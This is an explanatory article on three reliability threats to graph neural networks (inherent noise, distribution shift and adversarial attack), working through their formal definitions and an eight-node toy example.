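# Three reliability threats to graph neural networks: inherent noise, distribution shift and adversarial attack

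## Graph neural networks and the three threats

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a network, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds, or a bank's accounts and the payments between them. It computes a representation of each item in the network from the features of that item and its neighbours. Companies and laboratories use GNNs in finance, e-commerce and the search for new drugs and materials.

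A graph neural network (GNN) can fail because its data contain recording errors, because the data it encounters in use differ from its training data, or because someone altered the data to mislead it. Jintang Li, Bingzhe Wu and colleagues (2022) named these threats inherent noise, distribution shift and adversarial attack in *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning*. How each threat causes failures depends on how a GNN processes a graph.

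### Graphs, features and labels

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, where each edge joins two nodes. For computation, an adjacency matrix, A, represents the edges, with one row and one column for every node. *Learning How to Propagate Messages in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) sets the entry $A_{ij}$ to 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and to 0 otherwise. When edges have no direction, the matrix is symmetric, since an edge from i to j is also an edge from j to i. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks with Node Transition Probability-based Message Passing* (2020) uses a more general version that replaces the 1 with the edge's weight, so that a strong edge can count for more than a weak one.

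A second table, the feature matrix X, describes each node individually. It has one row per node and one column per feature. If the nodes are bank accounts, the columns might be the account's age and average balance. The labels, Y, are what the model learns to predict, such as "fraudulent" or "honest".

Node classification usually involves one graph in which only a small portion of the nodes have labels, and the model has to predict the missing labels from A, X and the known labels. In graph classification, as *Should Graph Neural Networks Use Features, Edges, Or Both?* (2021) explains, the model is given a collection of graphs with one label each and has to label graphs it has not seen before. Molecules are a common case. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which each molecule is a separate graph with its own nodes, edges and features.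 The label might state whether the molecule is toxic.

### Message passing

Almost all GNNs work by message passing. Every node starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that is initially its row of X. The model computes a message from each node's embedding and sends it along that node's edges. It then aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, for instance by summing or averaging them, and uses the result to update the node's embedding. A GNN with k layers runs k such rounds. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) traces the general scheme to Gilmer and colleagues (2017) and treats the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2017) as an instance of it.

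The GCN is a good one to look at because a single line describes its layer:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the embeddings of all nodes at layer l, and $H^{(0)}$ is X. The matrix $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal, which make every node its own neighbour, rescaled by the number of links each node has. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The rule for combining neighbours is fixed, so training adjusts only the weights, which all nodes share.

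### An example with eight nodes

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with one layer, one feature per node and no weights at all. Take eight nodes with these features:

| Node | v | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Node v has links to a, b and c. The model scores a node by averaging its value with those of its neighbours, and a positive score means class 1. The score for v is (0.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.6)/4 = 0.35, so the model correctly puts v in class 1. Nodes d, e, f and g have no link to v and do not affect its score.

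Now suppose a data entry error changed the feature of a from 1.0 to −1.0. The sum at v drops to −0.6 and the score to −0.15, so the model puts v in class 0. The feature of v and its three edges are all correct, but message passing carried the error to v from a neighbour's row of X.

A wrong edge has a similar effect. If the records show a link between v and e that does not exist, five values enter the mean instead of four, and v's score becomes (1.4 − 1.0)/5 = 0.08. The model still predicts class 1, but most of the margin is gone, and another small error could change the prediction.

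In a model that averages features, a single error affects a node's score more when the node has few neighbours. An error in one neighbour's feature moves v's score by a quarter of the error's size, but at a node with 99 neighbours it would move the score by only a hundredth.

A wrong feature can reach nodes as many steps away as the model has layers. After one layer, v's embedding contains the wrong value from a. The second layer passes that embedding to b and c, so both pick up a trace of the error even if neither is linked to a. If every node had ten neighbours and the graph had no loops, the error would reach 10 other nodes in a model with one layer, 100 with two and 910 with three, though it would weaken with distance. *Fast and Effective GNN Training through Sequences of Random Path Graphs* (2023) presents this reach as an advantage, because it lets a node's embedding capture information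 from distant parts of the graph. Adding layers therefore gives a node access to more distant information but also exposes it to more distant errors.

*A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about real data. Most GNNs use the input structure to propagate information, so errors in the structure disturb propagation and ultimately harm the model's performance. Errors in one node's features spread to its neighbours during training and gradually affect the final embeddings.

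Wrong labels affect a GNN through training, since in the standard setting it does not read labels as input. Training compares the predictions with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the training data wrongly give v the label 0, training pushes the weights towards assigning v's embedding to class 0. That embedding contains the features of a, b and c as well as v's own, so the messages determine which features become associated with the wrong label. Since all nodes share the weights, the mistake can then recur wherever a similar neighbourhood occurs. The toy model has no weights, so a wrong label could only change whether its prediction is counted as correct.

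Graph classification adds a readout step, which combines the node embeddings into a single representation of the graph, for instance by summing them. If the graph is a molecule, a wrong feature at one atom therefore enters the representation of the whole molecule. Message passing cannot carry the error to another molecule, because no edge joins the two. But if the molecule with the error was in the training set, it can still worsen predictions for other molecules through the learned weights.

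### Transductive and inductive training, and homophily

Because messages cross edges, test nodes can affect what the model learns if they are in the graph during training. In transductive training, the experimenter splits the nodes of one graph into a training set and a test set but leaves the graph whole, so the model can use the test nodes' features and edges, but not their labels. In inductive training, the experimenter withholds the test nodes' features and edges until training is over.

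Suppose that a is a training node and v a test node. Transductive training mixes v's feature into the embedding of a, and the weights adapt to the mixture. Inductive training first removes v and its three edges. *Between-Sample Relationship in Learning Tabular Data Using Graph and Attention Networks* (2023) states that the transductive setting can produce better test scores because training and test nodes take part in learning together, while the inductive setting gives less biased results because no information leaks from the test nodes into the model. A false edge at a test node can distort the weights in the transductive setting because it is present during training, whereas in the inductive setting it can spoil only later predictions.

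Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Scientific papers, for example, mostly cite papers from their own field. Averaging over neighbours suits such graphs because the neighbours' features tend to indicate the right class. In the eight-node example, if the sign of a node's feature indicates its class, two of v's three neighbours share v's class, and the mean has the correct sign despite c. Some graphs have the opposite tendency, heterophily. A graph of fraudsters who deal mainly with honest customers would be heterophilous, and a plain average would pull a node towards the wrong class even if the data contained no errors.

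A popular repair also relies on homophily. *A Review of Trustworthy Graph Learning*, a short overview from the same group, describes pruning suspicious edges before training or testing, based on the observation that perturbed or noisy nodes have little in common with some of their neighbours. Pruning can also remove genuine edges. In the eight-node graph, a rule that cut every edge between nodes whose features have opposite signs would remove the false edge between v and e, but also the genuine edge between v and c.

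### The survey and its definitions

Several surveys already covered attacks on GNNs and defences against them when Li, of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, and Wu, of Tencent AI Lab, first posted *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* in February 2022. The abstract of that first version describes the earlier surveys as mostly about attack and defence. Li, Wu and their co-authors set out to add inherent noise and distribution shift, and to discuss how the three threats relate to one another.

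The survey has had two subtitles. The first version used "Adversarial Attack, Inherent Noise, and Distribution Shift", and the May 2023 revision changed it to "Inherent Noise, Distribution Shift, and Adversarial Attack". The February 2022 listing also puts Wu first among the authors, so some later works cite the survey as "Wu et al.".

Wu and colleagues adopted this division in their longer survey, where they define each threat in words and with a formula. Inherent noise is irreducible noise in a graph's structure, in its node attributes (features), or in the labels of nodes or graphs. Distribution shift is a difference between the training and testing distributions. An adversarial attack is a manipulative human action that aims to make the model misbehave through carefully designed patterns or perturbations of the original data.

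The survey's definition of noise as "irreducible" is best read as meaning that no real process of collecting data removes all of it, because the survey also reviews methods that reduce noise by pruning irrelevant edges and correcting wrong labels. Besides wrong entries, the survey counts as noise correctly recorded edges that are irrelevant to the task, and the information lost when a program converts text into a list of numbers.

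Wu and colleagues divide distribution shift into two situations. In domain generalisation, the training and testing data come from distinct domains. For example, a drug discovery model may have to evaluate molecules whose scaffolds, the core structures that chemists build on, differ from those in its training data. In sub-population shift, the same groups occur in both the training and testing data but in different proportions.

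Two typical examples of adversarial attacks are adversarial samples and backdoor triggers. An adversarial sample is an input that an attacker has perturbed so that the model gets it wrong. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker trains the model to respond to, while the model behaves normally until the pattern appears.

A figure in the survey shows where the threats arise on the path from raw data to prediction. First, an annotator labels a node "cross" when it is really a "circle". Then a biased sample makes the training nodes differ from the test nodes. Once the data are complete, an attacker alters a few edges, and the model misclassifies a node. The survey's revised title lists the threats in the same order. Noise and shift arise unintentionally while the data are being created, and the deliberate attack comes afterward. *A Review of Trustworthy Graph Learning* adds that the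 attacker may act before training or before testing.

The same three threats can occur in the eight-node example. An annotator gives b the wrong label. The team then trains on a, b, f and g because those nodes are available. All four have features of 0.8 or more, while three of the four test nodes have negative features. Finally, someone who wants the model to put v in class 0 adds an edge between v and a node with a strongly negative feature.

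### Later uses of the division

The longer survey, by twenty authors, appeared in May 2022. It treats reliability as one requirement of a trustworthy GNN, alongside accuracy, explainability and privacy protection, and its discussion of reliability repeats the three threats and the picture. That August, the tutorial *Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) presented the same material at KDD, a large data mining conference. Junzhou Huang, one of the twenty authors, teaches the three-way division at the University of Texas at Arlington. In his slides, *CSE6392 Lecture3*, he describes inherent noise as noisy edges, features or labels, which is probably the handiest short description.

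GreatX, a toolbox for the programming library PyTorch, defines reliability on graphs as robustness against the three threats and refers users to the survey for details. The survey had tried to correct a preoccupation with attackers, but the toolbox largely kept that focus. Its package page lists twelve techniques against adversarial attacks, four against inherent noise and none against distribution shift. A later copy of the documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *GreatX* page reproduces from 2024, still has no section on shift. The toolbox's original name, GraphWar, which its developers used until June 2022, described the contents fairly well. For distribution shift, Huang's lecture turns to a separate tool, DrugOOD, a set of benchmarks for drug design.

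Most of these uses come from the survey's own authors, so they are weak evidence that the wider field has adopted the scheme. Other work draws some of the same distinctions. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) calls label noise and shifts in the distribution of features common but fundamentally different problems. It tests them separately on an artificial homophilic graph that let the researchers control each factor. The task was regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class, and the researchers did 410 runs over 41 configurations.

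Under label noise, the models' performance stayed fairly stable until about half the labels were corrupt, then fell sharply. Under extreme shift, the mean squared error on the test data rose by a factor of 48 to 316, depending on the model and setting, and the correlation between predictions and true values dropped by 73% to 89%. On this graph, at least, a model's tolerance of noise was not a reliable guide to its tolerance of shift. Shift is not necessarily the worse threat in general, since moderate noise and extreme shift are not equally severe.

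## Writing each threat down formally

*Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* defines each threat in one line of mathematics. In all three, G = (A, X) is the clean graph, as it would be without error or tampering, and Y holds the true labels. The survey calls the clean graph the "oracle graph".

Its formula for inherent noise is:

$$\mathcal{D} = (A + \epsilon_a,\; X + \epsilon_x,\; Y + \epsilon_y)$$

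Here D is the observed dataset, and the three ε terms are the errors in its edges, features and labels. In the eight-node example, the false link between v and e puts a 1 in $\epsilon_a$ at row v, column e and at row e, column v. The data entry error that changed a's feature from 1.0 to −1.0 puts −2.0 in a's row of $\epsilon_x$.

For distribution shift, the survey writes:

$$P_{\text{train}}(G, Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(G, Y)$$

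P(G, Y) is a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of a graph and its labels.

An adversarial attack is the solution of a search:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\max_{\hat{G} \approx G} \mathcal{L}(\hat{G}, Y)$$

The loss, L, measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The sign ≈ restricts the search to graphs close to the clean one, and "arg max" picks the graph among them with the highest loss. The attacker gives the model that graph, Ĝ.

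The formulas describe noise through a dataset, distribution shift through a comparison of two distributions, and adversarial attack through the solution to an optimisation problem. These are different kinds of object, so one faulty graph can fit all three descriptions. The formulas are also too loose to use as they stand. Without a clean copy to compare with, or a rule for how probable each error is, the noise formula fits every dataset and every guess at the clean graph, because subtracting one from the other always gives some ε.

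### Errors in edges, features and labels

The plus signs in the noise formula cause the first difficulty. Each entry of A is 0 or 1, and adding an ordinary random number to it would produce 0.3 of an edge, or 1.2 edges. That makes sense only if edges have weights. In an unweighted graph, $\epsilon_a$ can be +1 where there is no edge, −1 where there is one, and 0 anywhere. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, have a compact way to write such changes, which they use for deliberate edits but which suits errors equally well:

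$$A' = A + B \circ (\bar{A} - A)$$

B is a table of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each pair of nodes to change. $\bar{A}$ has a 1 for every pair of different nodes without an edge, and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. $\bar{A} - A$ is −1 where an edge exists, so a 1 in B removes that edge. It is +1 where two different nodes have no edge, so a 1 in B adds an edge.

To simulate noise, an experimenter then needs a probability for each mark. Additions and deletions need separate probabilities, because most graphs have far more absent edges than present ones. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists the citation graph Cora-ML with 2,995 nodes and 8,158 edges, which leaves almost 4.5 million pairs of papers without a link. Changing each pair with a probability of 1% would delete about 80 true edges and add about 45,000 false ones, so false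 edges would far outnumber true ones.

Addition works for features that are measurements, such as an account's average balance, but not for yes-or-no features, which, like edges, can only flip. It also can't represent a missing value.

Labels need a different repair. Classes are names, even if a program stores them as numbers. If 3 stands for chemistry and 4 for history, adding 1 to a chemistry paper's label is not a small error, and adding 0.5 is not an error anyone could make. The usual replacement for $\epsilon_y$ is a transition matrix, T, with one row and one column per class. Kim and colleagues define its entries as

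$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{Y} = j \mid Y = i)$$

where Y is the true label and Ỹ the recorded one. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an annotator records a node of class i as class j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. If annotators mislabel 20% of honest accounts as fraudulent and 20% of fraudulent accounts as honest, the matrix has 0.8 in both diagonal positions and 0.2 in the other two.

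Nodes of the same class often differ in how easy they are to mislabel. For example, an honest account with mostly fraudulent neighbours is more likely to look fraudulent. One matrix for the whole graph cannot represent these differences, so Kim and colleagues also define a larger table with one row per node and one column per class. To build a noisy dataset, they set a noise rate, which is the share of labels that will be wrong. They then draw that share of nodes, favouring those that are easier to mislabel according to the table, and draw a wrong class for each. An experimenter can therefore vary the amount of noise independently of where it falls. The finished dataset contains both the true and the recorded labels.

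The survey's plus sign is correct when the labels are numbers. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* uses a regression task and adds random errors with a mean of zero to a chosen proportion of the training labels. It varies that proportion and the typical size of the errors separately.

In their longer survey, Wu and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$ instead of D, which defines noise as a property of the training data. An experimenter can corrupt training labels without changing test labels. In transductive training, edges and features are harder to separate into training and test data, since a false edge between a training node and a test node belongs to both sets.

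Measuring ε also requires a definition of the "clean" graph G. The survey counts correct but irrelevant edges as noise. If G is an accurate record of who is linked to whom, such an edge has an $\epsilon_a$ of zero, so the formula does not count it. Counting it as an error would require defining G as the graph that best serves the task, and that graph changes with the task. For example, a link between two colleagues helps predict where they work but not their blood groups. It is safer to reserve ε for errors in the record and to treat irrelevant edges as a problem of choosing the graph.

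### Distributions when there is only one graph

In graph classification, the shift formula works as written. A collection of molecules contains many draws from P(G, Y), and the molecules a laboratory tests next year may come from a different distribution. In node classification, however, the single graph is only one draw, which is not enough to estimate a distribution.

Qitian Wu, Junchi Yan and their co-authors make this objection in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, and they answer it by cutting the graph into overlapping pieces. The ego-graph of a node v, written $G_v$, consists of v and all nodes within L steps of it, with their features and the edges among them. Each ego-graph, paired with the label of its central node, counts as one example. A graph of a thousand nodes then supplies a thousand examples, and the shift formula becomes

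$$P_{\text{train}}(G_v, y_v) \neq P_{\text{test}}(G_v, y_v)$$

where $y_v$ is the label of v. A natural choice for L is the number of layers in the model, which limits how far messages travel. For the one-layer toy model, the ego-graph of v contains only v, a, b and c.

Qitian Wu and colleagues describe the data as generated in two steps. First, an environment, which stands for everything about the time, place or source that shapes the data, produces a whole graph. Each node then receives a label with a probability that depends on its ego-graph and the environment. Distribution shift means that the training and test nodes come from different environments, such as two different years in a payment network.

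This repair relies on an assumption. Once the ego-graph of v is known, the rest of the graph must provide no further information about v's label. The probability of all the labels together is then the product of the probabilities for the individual nodes:

$$P(Y \mid G, e) = \prod_{v} P(y_v \mid G_v, e)$$

Here e is the environment. The assumption can fail, for example, when one criminal runs two accounts five steps apart. Their labels then agree for a reason that neither ego-graph contains, so learning that one account is fraudulent would change the odds that the other is too.

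Ego-graphs also overlap. A node with 99 neighbours appears in at least 100 of them, so a thousand ego-graphs hold less independent information than a thousand molecules. An apparent difference between training and test nodes may be caused by a few highly connected nodes close to one group. Ego-graphs still provide countable quantities for the formula, such as the share of nodes in each group with more than ten neighbours.

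Qitian Wu and colleagues use a small model of a citation network to show how a change of environment hurts. Each paper has two features. The venue that published it helps determine its topic in every environment. Its citation index reflects the topic too, but the environment distorts it. They then work out which weights minimise the average squared error over many environments:

$$\theta_{\text{venue}} = \frac{1+\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{citations}} = \frac{1}{2+\sigma^2}$$

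σ measures how much the distortion varies between environments. The ideal weights would be 1 for the venue and 0 for the citation index, since only the venue has a stable relation to the topic. Training instead produces 2/3 and 1/3 when σ = 1, and about 1/2 and 1/2 when σ is near 0. The less the training environments vary, the more the model relies on the citation index, and the worse it does when citation habits change. The damage therefore depends on what differs between the distributions and whether the model uses it, while the sign ≠ shows only that the distributions differ.

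A precise description of a shift has to state which part of the distribution changed and by how much. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(G_v, y_v) = P(G_v)\,P(y_v \mid G_v)$$

Covariate shift changes only the first factor, while concept shift changes the second. Label shift is defined using the opposite split, into class frequencies and the distribution of inputs within each class. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* constructs a clear case of covariate shift. The mean of its test feature distribution is about five standard deviations from the training mean, and the spread also differs. The same equation computes the labels from the features in both sets, so the relation from input to label does not change.

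Now suppose that every feature in the eight-node graph reads 0.5 lower at test time, perhaps because the bank installed new software. The average at v drops from 0.35 to −0.15, and the model wrongly puts v in class 0. The nodes and their labels have not changed. If the sign of the average indicated the class in the training data, a node with an average of −0.15 belonged to class 0 then, but v now has that average and belongs to class 1. The correct cut-off has moved from 0 to −0.5. Both factors have changed, so this is not pure covariate shift. If v and its neighbours had really changed, and v's class with them, the model's prediction would have been right.

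### Closeness and the attacker's budget

In the attack formula, most of the difficulty is in the sign ≈. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the whole graph. The usual repair is a budget, Δ. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, add up all changes to features and edges and require the total to stay within it:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{k} |X_{uk} - X'_{uk}| + \sum_{u<w} |A_{uw} - A'_{uw}| \leq \Delta$$

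The first sum runs over every feature k of every node u. The second counts each pair of nodes once, so adding the edge between v and d contributes 1 even though it changes two entries of A.

This budget determines how much feature change counts the same as one edge change, and that amount depends on the features' units. In the eight-node example, v's score is positive because four features add up to 1.4. To make it negative by changing one of them, an attacker has to lower that feature by more than 1.4. With Δ = 1, the budget rules out that change but allows one new edge. If the bank recorded the same features in units ten times larger, every value would shrink to a tenth, and lowering one feature by just over 0.14 would be enough. The budget would then allow the attack, even though the accounts and the model's predictions would be the same.

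*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) defines a distance between two graphs that explicitly weights edge differences by α and feature differences by β. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives a distance for feature attacks alone. The distance is the smallest value over all ways of renumbering the nodes, so reordering the nodes does not count as a change.

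A budget may still permit changes that anyone would notice. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, add two conditions to a limit on the number of edges. No node may lose its last edge, and the distribution of degrees, the number of links each node has, may change only marginally. They write Φ(G) for the set of graphs that meet all the conditions. Replacing ≈ with membership of Φ(G) gives a precise statement of an attack on a trained model:

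$$\max_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\hat{G}), Y)$$

The formula now includes the model f and its weights θ because a graph that fools one model may not fool another. Y is the same before and after the attack, on the assumption that tampering changes the model's input but not the true labels. This assumption is reasonable if someone inserts a false payment into a database. It is less clearly reasonable if a fraudster recruits an honest customer through a real payment, since the customer's true class may then change too.

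Attackers seldom know Y for the nodes they want to affect. Abbahaddou and colleagues therefore count an attack as valid when the model's output on the altered graph differs from its output on the original. Under this definition, an edit that corrects a wrong prediction is also a valid attack, even though it isn't harmful.

The formula also describes a perfect attacker, but no one can be sure of finding the maximum except on very small graphs. A graph of 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million pairs, so a budget of exactly five edge changes allows roughly 1.5 × 10³¹ combinations. Zügner and Günnemann call exhaustive search infeasible. They also point out that an edge can't change by a tiny amount, so the standard method of following the slope of the loss in small steps does not apply directly. Practical attacks are therefore approximations, and the damage they do is a lower limit on what a perfect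 attacker could achieve.

When the set of permitted graphs is finite, at least one of them maximizes the loss, but the attack may still fail. If node d were absent from the eight-node graph, the most damaging single-edge change at v would be a link to e, which would leave the score at 0.08 and the prediction correct. A statement about attacks therefore needs a criterion for success as well as a loss. For v, an attack succeeds if it makes the score negative.

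### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An evasion attack alters the data a trained model reads without changing the model. A poisoning attack alters the data before training, so the model's weights depend on the attack. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) derives both from one general formula, which describes evasion if the defender trains on the original graph and poisoning if the defender trains on the altered one.

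Zügner and Günnemann write the poisoning problem in two levels:

$$\min_{\hat{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(\hat{G}))$$

The equation on the right describes ordinary training, in which the defender finds the weights θ* that best fit the labelled nodes, but on the altered graph. On the left, the attacker chooses the altered graph, taking into account the weights that training on it will produce. The attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ because it is the negative of a loss that the attacker wants to raise.

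A small extension of the toy model shows why the second level matters. Suppose the model learns its cut-off instead of using zero, and sets it halfway between the average scores of the labelled nodes in each class. If those averages are 0.8 for class 1 and −0.8 for class 0, the cut-off is 0, and v, with a score of 0.35, is in class 1. An attacker now adds edges among other nodes until the average for class 0 rises to 0. Retraining moves the cut-off to 0.4. The score of v is still 0.35, because the attacker did not change v or its neighbours, but the model now puts v in class 0. The one-level formula keeps the cut-off fixed, so it would show these edges having no effect on v's class.

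To solve the two-level problem approximately, Zügner and Günnemann treat the table of edges, A, as a setting of the training process, like the number of layers. They train a simplified GCN as a stand-in for the defender's model, which the attacker does not know. They then calculate how the loss after training would change with each entry of A. The algorithm makes the permitted edge change with the highest estimated effect, then recalculates and repeats until it has used up the budget.

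The attacker in this scheme cannot see the test labels, so it needs a substitute for the test loss. One option is to use the loss on the labelled nodes, on the reasoning that a model that cannot fit its training data will probably do badly on other nodes too. The other is to predict the missing labels with the attacker's own model and treat the predictions as true.

An attack designed without accounting for retraining may still succeed more often after the model is retrained. Ngo and colleagues attack each target node once, then measure the result on both the original trained model and a model retrained on the altered graph. On the citation graph CiteSeer, with Δ = 1, the attack Nettack made a GCN misclassify 28.1% of the target nodes before retraining and 36.4% after. The rate for another attack, PR-BCD, barely changed, from 34.5% to 34.3%. Anyone who reports a success rate therefore needs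 to state whether the model was retrained on the altered graph.

Some attacks do not fit even the repaired formulas. An attacker who falsifies training labels changes Y, which both formulas hold constant. An attacker who installs a backdoor does not want to maximise the overall loss, because the model has to seem normal until the trigger appears. Each of these attacks needs its own objective and list of permitted changes.

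### The same changes, averaged or maximised

Defining the set of permitted changes precisely makes noise and attack directly comparable. Suppose the set contains every change to a single edge at v. There are seven such changes, because v can lose any of its three edges or gain an edge to any of the four nodes it isn't connected to.

| Change at v | Calculation | Score | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
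| Remove a | 0.4/3 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Remove b | 0.6/3 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Remove c | 2.0/3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Add d | −0.6/5 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Add e | 0.4/5 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Add f | 2.3/5 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Add g | 2.6/5 | 0.52 | 1 |

Only the link to d flips the prediction. Three of the other changes (removing c, or adding f or g) raise the score. If an accident makes one of the seven changes at random, all equally likely, it causes an error 1 time in 7. An attacker who knows the features and the model picks d and succeeds every time. The possible changes are the same in both cases, but the threat from noise is the average error over them, while the threat from an attack is the maximum. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) likewise treats random and adversarial perturbations as two forms of one operation.

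The average depends on the probabilities of the errors as well as on the set. Equal probabilities are an assumption, and other assumptions give other rates. If a single accidental change can affect any pair of nodes in the graph, the chance of flipping v falls to 1 in 28, because 21 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight nodes do not involve v and cannot affect its score in a one-layer model. If exactly two accidental changes occur at v, the chance rises to 1 in 3, because 7 of the 21 possible combinations bring the score to zero or below. The attacker succeeds in all three situations. A claim that a model tolerates noise is therefore incomplete without the probabilities of the errors, whereas a claim about attacks needs only the permitted set, the attacker's goal and the model.

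Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that researchers should use averages for attacks as well, because they mostly test defences against the worst outcome and ignore how likely each attack is. They define a model's expected vulnerability as the probability that its output moves by more than a set amount when the graph changes within the budget. This is a sensible measure if a defender faces many attackers of varying skill. But averaging over many harmless changes can obscure an attack that works reliably. At v, the average is 1/7, while the worst case is certain failure.

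The paper includes a lemma that expected robustness implies "worst-case" robustness with the same bound. The lemma relies on the paper's own definition of worst-case robustness. In the ordinary sense, a low average does not guarantee the same bound on the worst case, and the table above is a counterexample.

The same problem can also include both an average and a maximum. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) considers an attacker who may add or delete up to m edges, and looks for the changes that cause the largest expected disturbance to the embeddings. It compares this attack with an earlier one that uses a worst-case measure of the disturbance. Both attacks are deliberate, so an expectation in a formula does not prove that the formula describes noise.

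### Where one fault satisfies several formulas

Label noise can produce a distribution shift without any change in the world. Take 1,000 training accounts, of which 100 are fraudulent, and let annotators mislabel 20% of each class. They record 80 of the fraudulent accounts correctly, and they record 180 of the 900 honest accounts as fraudulent. The training data therefore contain 260 "fraudulent" accounts, or 26%, and only 80 of these, or 31%, are really fraudulent. In general, the recorded frequency of a class is

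$$P(\tilde{Y} = j) = \sum_i P(Y = i)\,T_{ij}$$

which here gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

If the test labels are correct, 10% of test accounts are fraudulent, compared with 26% recorded as fraudulent in training. Noise alone has made the joint distributions differ, so the data satisfy the shift formula. Formally, the noise is a concept shift, because the features and edges stay the same while their relation to the recorded label changes. It is not label shift, even though the class frequencies have changed, because label shift requires the accounts within each class to stay the same, and 69% of the accounts labelled fraudulent in training are honest. If fraudulent and honest accounts were equally common, the recorded frequencies would stay at 50% and a check of class frequencies would not detect the noise, even though one label in five was wrong.

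If the annotators also mislabel the test accounts at the same rate, both sets show 26% and the two joint distributions agree, so the shift is gone but the noise remains. *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* notes that all three threats can be seen as a "mismatch" between training and testing samples. Here the mismatch is between the recorded labels and the true ones, and it is the same in both samples. A model that learned the recorded labels perfectly would give an account with a true fraud probability of p a probability of 0.2 + 0.6p. It would give a certainly honest account 20%, and that figure would look correct when checked against the test labels.

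Attacks also overlap with distribution shift. For a model with fixed weights, the joint distribution of ego-graphs and labels determines the expected error rate. If tampering at test time raises that rate from 5% to 30%, the distribution must have changed, so every attack that succeeds in this sense creates a distribution shift. Distributions also change when nobody interferes, so not every shift comes from an attack. An attack on one node in a graph of 3,000 may alter only a handful of ego-graphs, a shift too small for any comparison of averages to reveal.

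Researchers already use this overlap. *Revisiting Attack-caused Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an adversarial attack to give the training and test sets different degrees of heterophily, then measures how well methods for finding suspicious nodes cope with the resulting shift. Qitian Wu and colleagues use attack-like edits to imitate natural variation. To prepare a model for unknown environments, they train programs to add and delete edges, within a limit, so that the model's losses become as unequal as possible.

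Noise and poisoning can also share a procedure and differ only in the rule for choosing which edges to change. *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?* (2019) changes the edges of a graph, retrains the model and measures the effect. The paper notes that work on attacks calls this setting poisoning, although its own changes are not adversarial.

### What is left to origin and intent

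The formulas differ most clearly in that rule. In the noise formula, the errors come from the process that produced the data, and neither the model nor its loss appears. An attack formula contains both, because the attacker chooses changes for their effect on the model. If an attack is written as a noise term $\epsilon_a$, its values depend on the model's weights θ and would change if the defender switched to another model. This difference can show up in the graph. *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that the edges changed by attacks are distributed unevenly across the graph, whereas errors that affect all pairs of nodes with equal probability would show no such pattern.

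The shift formula states only that the data differ between two stages, a difference that an error, a new market or a saboteur can each produce. Because it does not specify the cause, it is the broadest of the three descriptions and the least informative about what to do next.

The definitions do not settle which threat the features that read 0.5 too low represent. As noise, they are an $\epsilon_x$ of −0.5 for every node in the test data. As shift, they are a change in the distribution of ego-graphs and in its relation to the labels. If a saboteur recalibrated the software, they are an attack that used 8 × 0.5 = 4 units of the budget of Ngo and colleagues. The attack was inefficient, since lowering one feature in v's neighbourhood by slightly more than 1.4 would have flipped v, and using all 4 units on that feature would have brought the score down to −0.65 instead of −0.15. Taken literally,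 the "arg max" excludes this saboteur because the altered graph is not the worst one available, although most people would still call it an attack.

For this reason, Zügner and Günnemann distinguish attacks from natural outliers in words, by whether someone created them deliberately to mislead a model. No formula over A, X and Y can express that intent. A false edge between v and d produces the same entry in $\epsilon_a$, the same altered ego-graph and the same score of −0.12 whether a clerk mistyped an account number or an intruder inserted the record. To tell an error from an attack, an investigator needs evidence from outside the graph, such as the log of who wrote the entry and when.

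## Deciding which category a fault belongs to

The formulas for the three threats overlap, so classifying a fault requires knowing how it arose. *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* notes that inherent noise and distribution shift typically arise during data generation, from sampling bias or "environment noise", and are not deliberate. Malicious attackers design adversarial attacks after the data generation phase.

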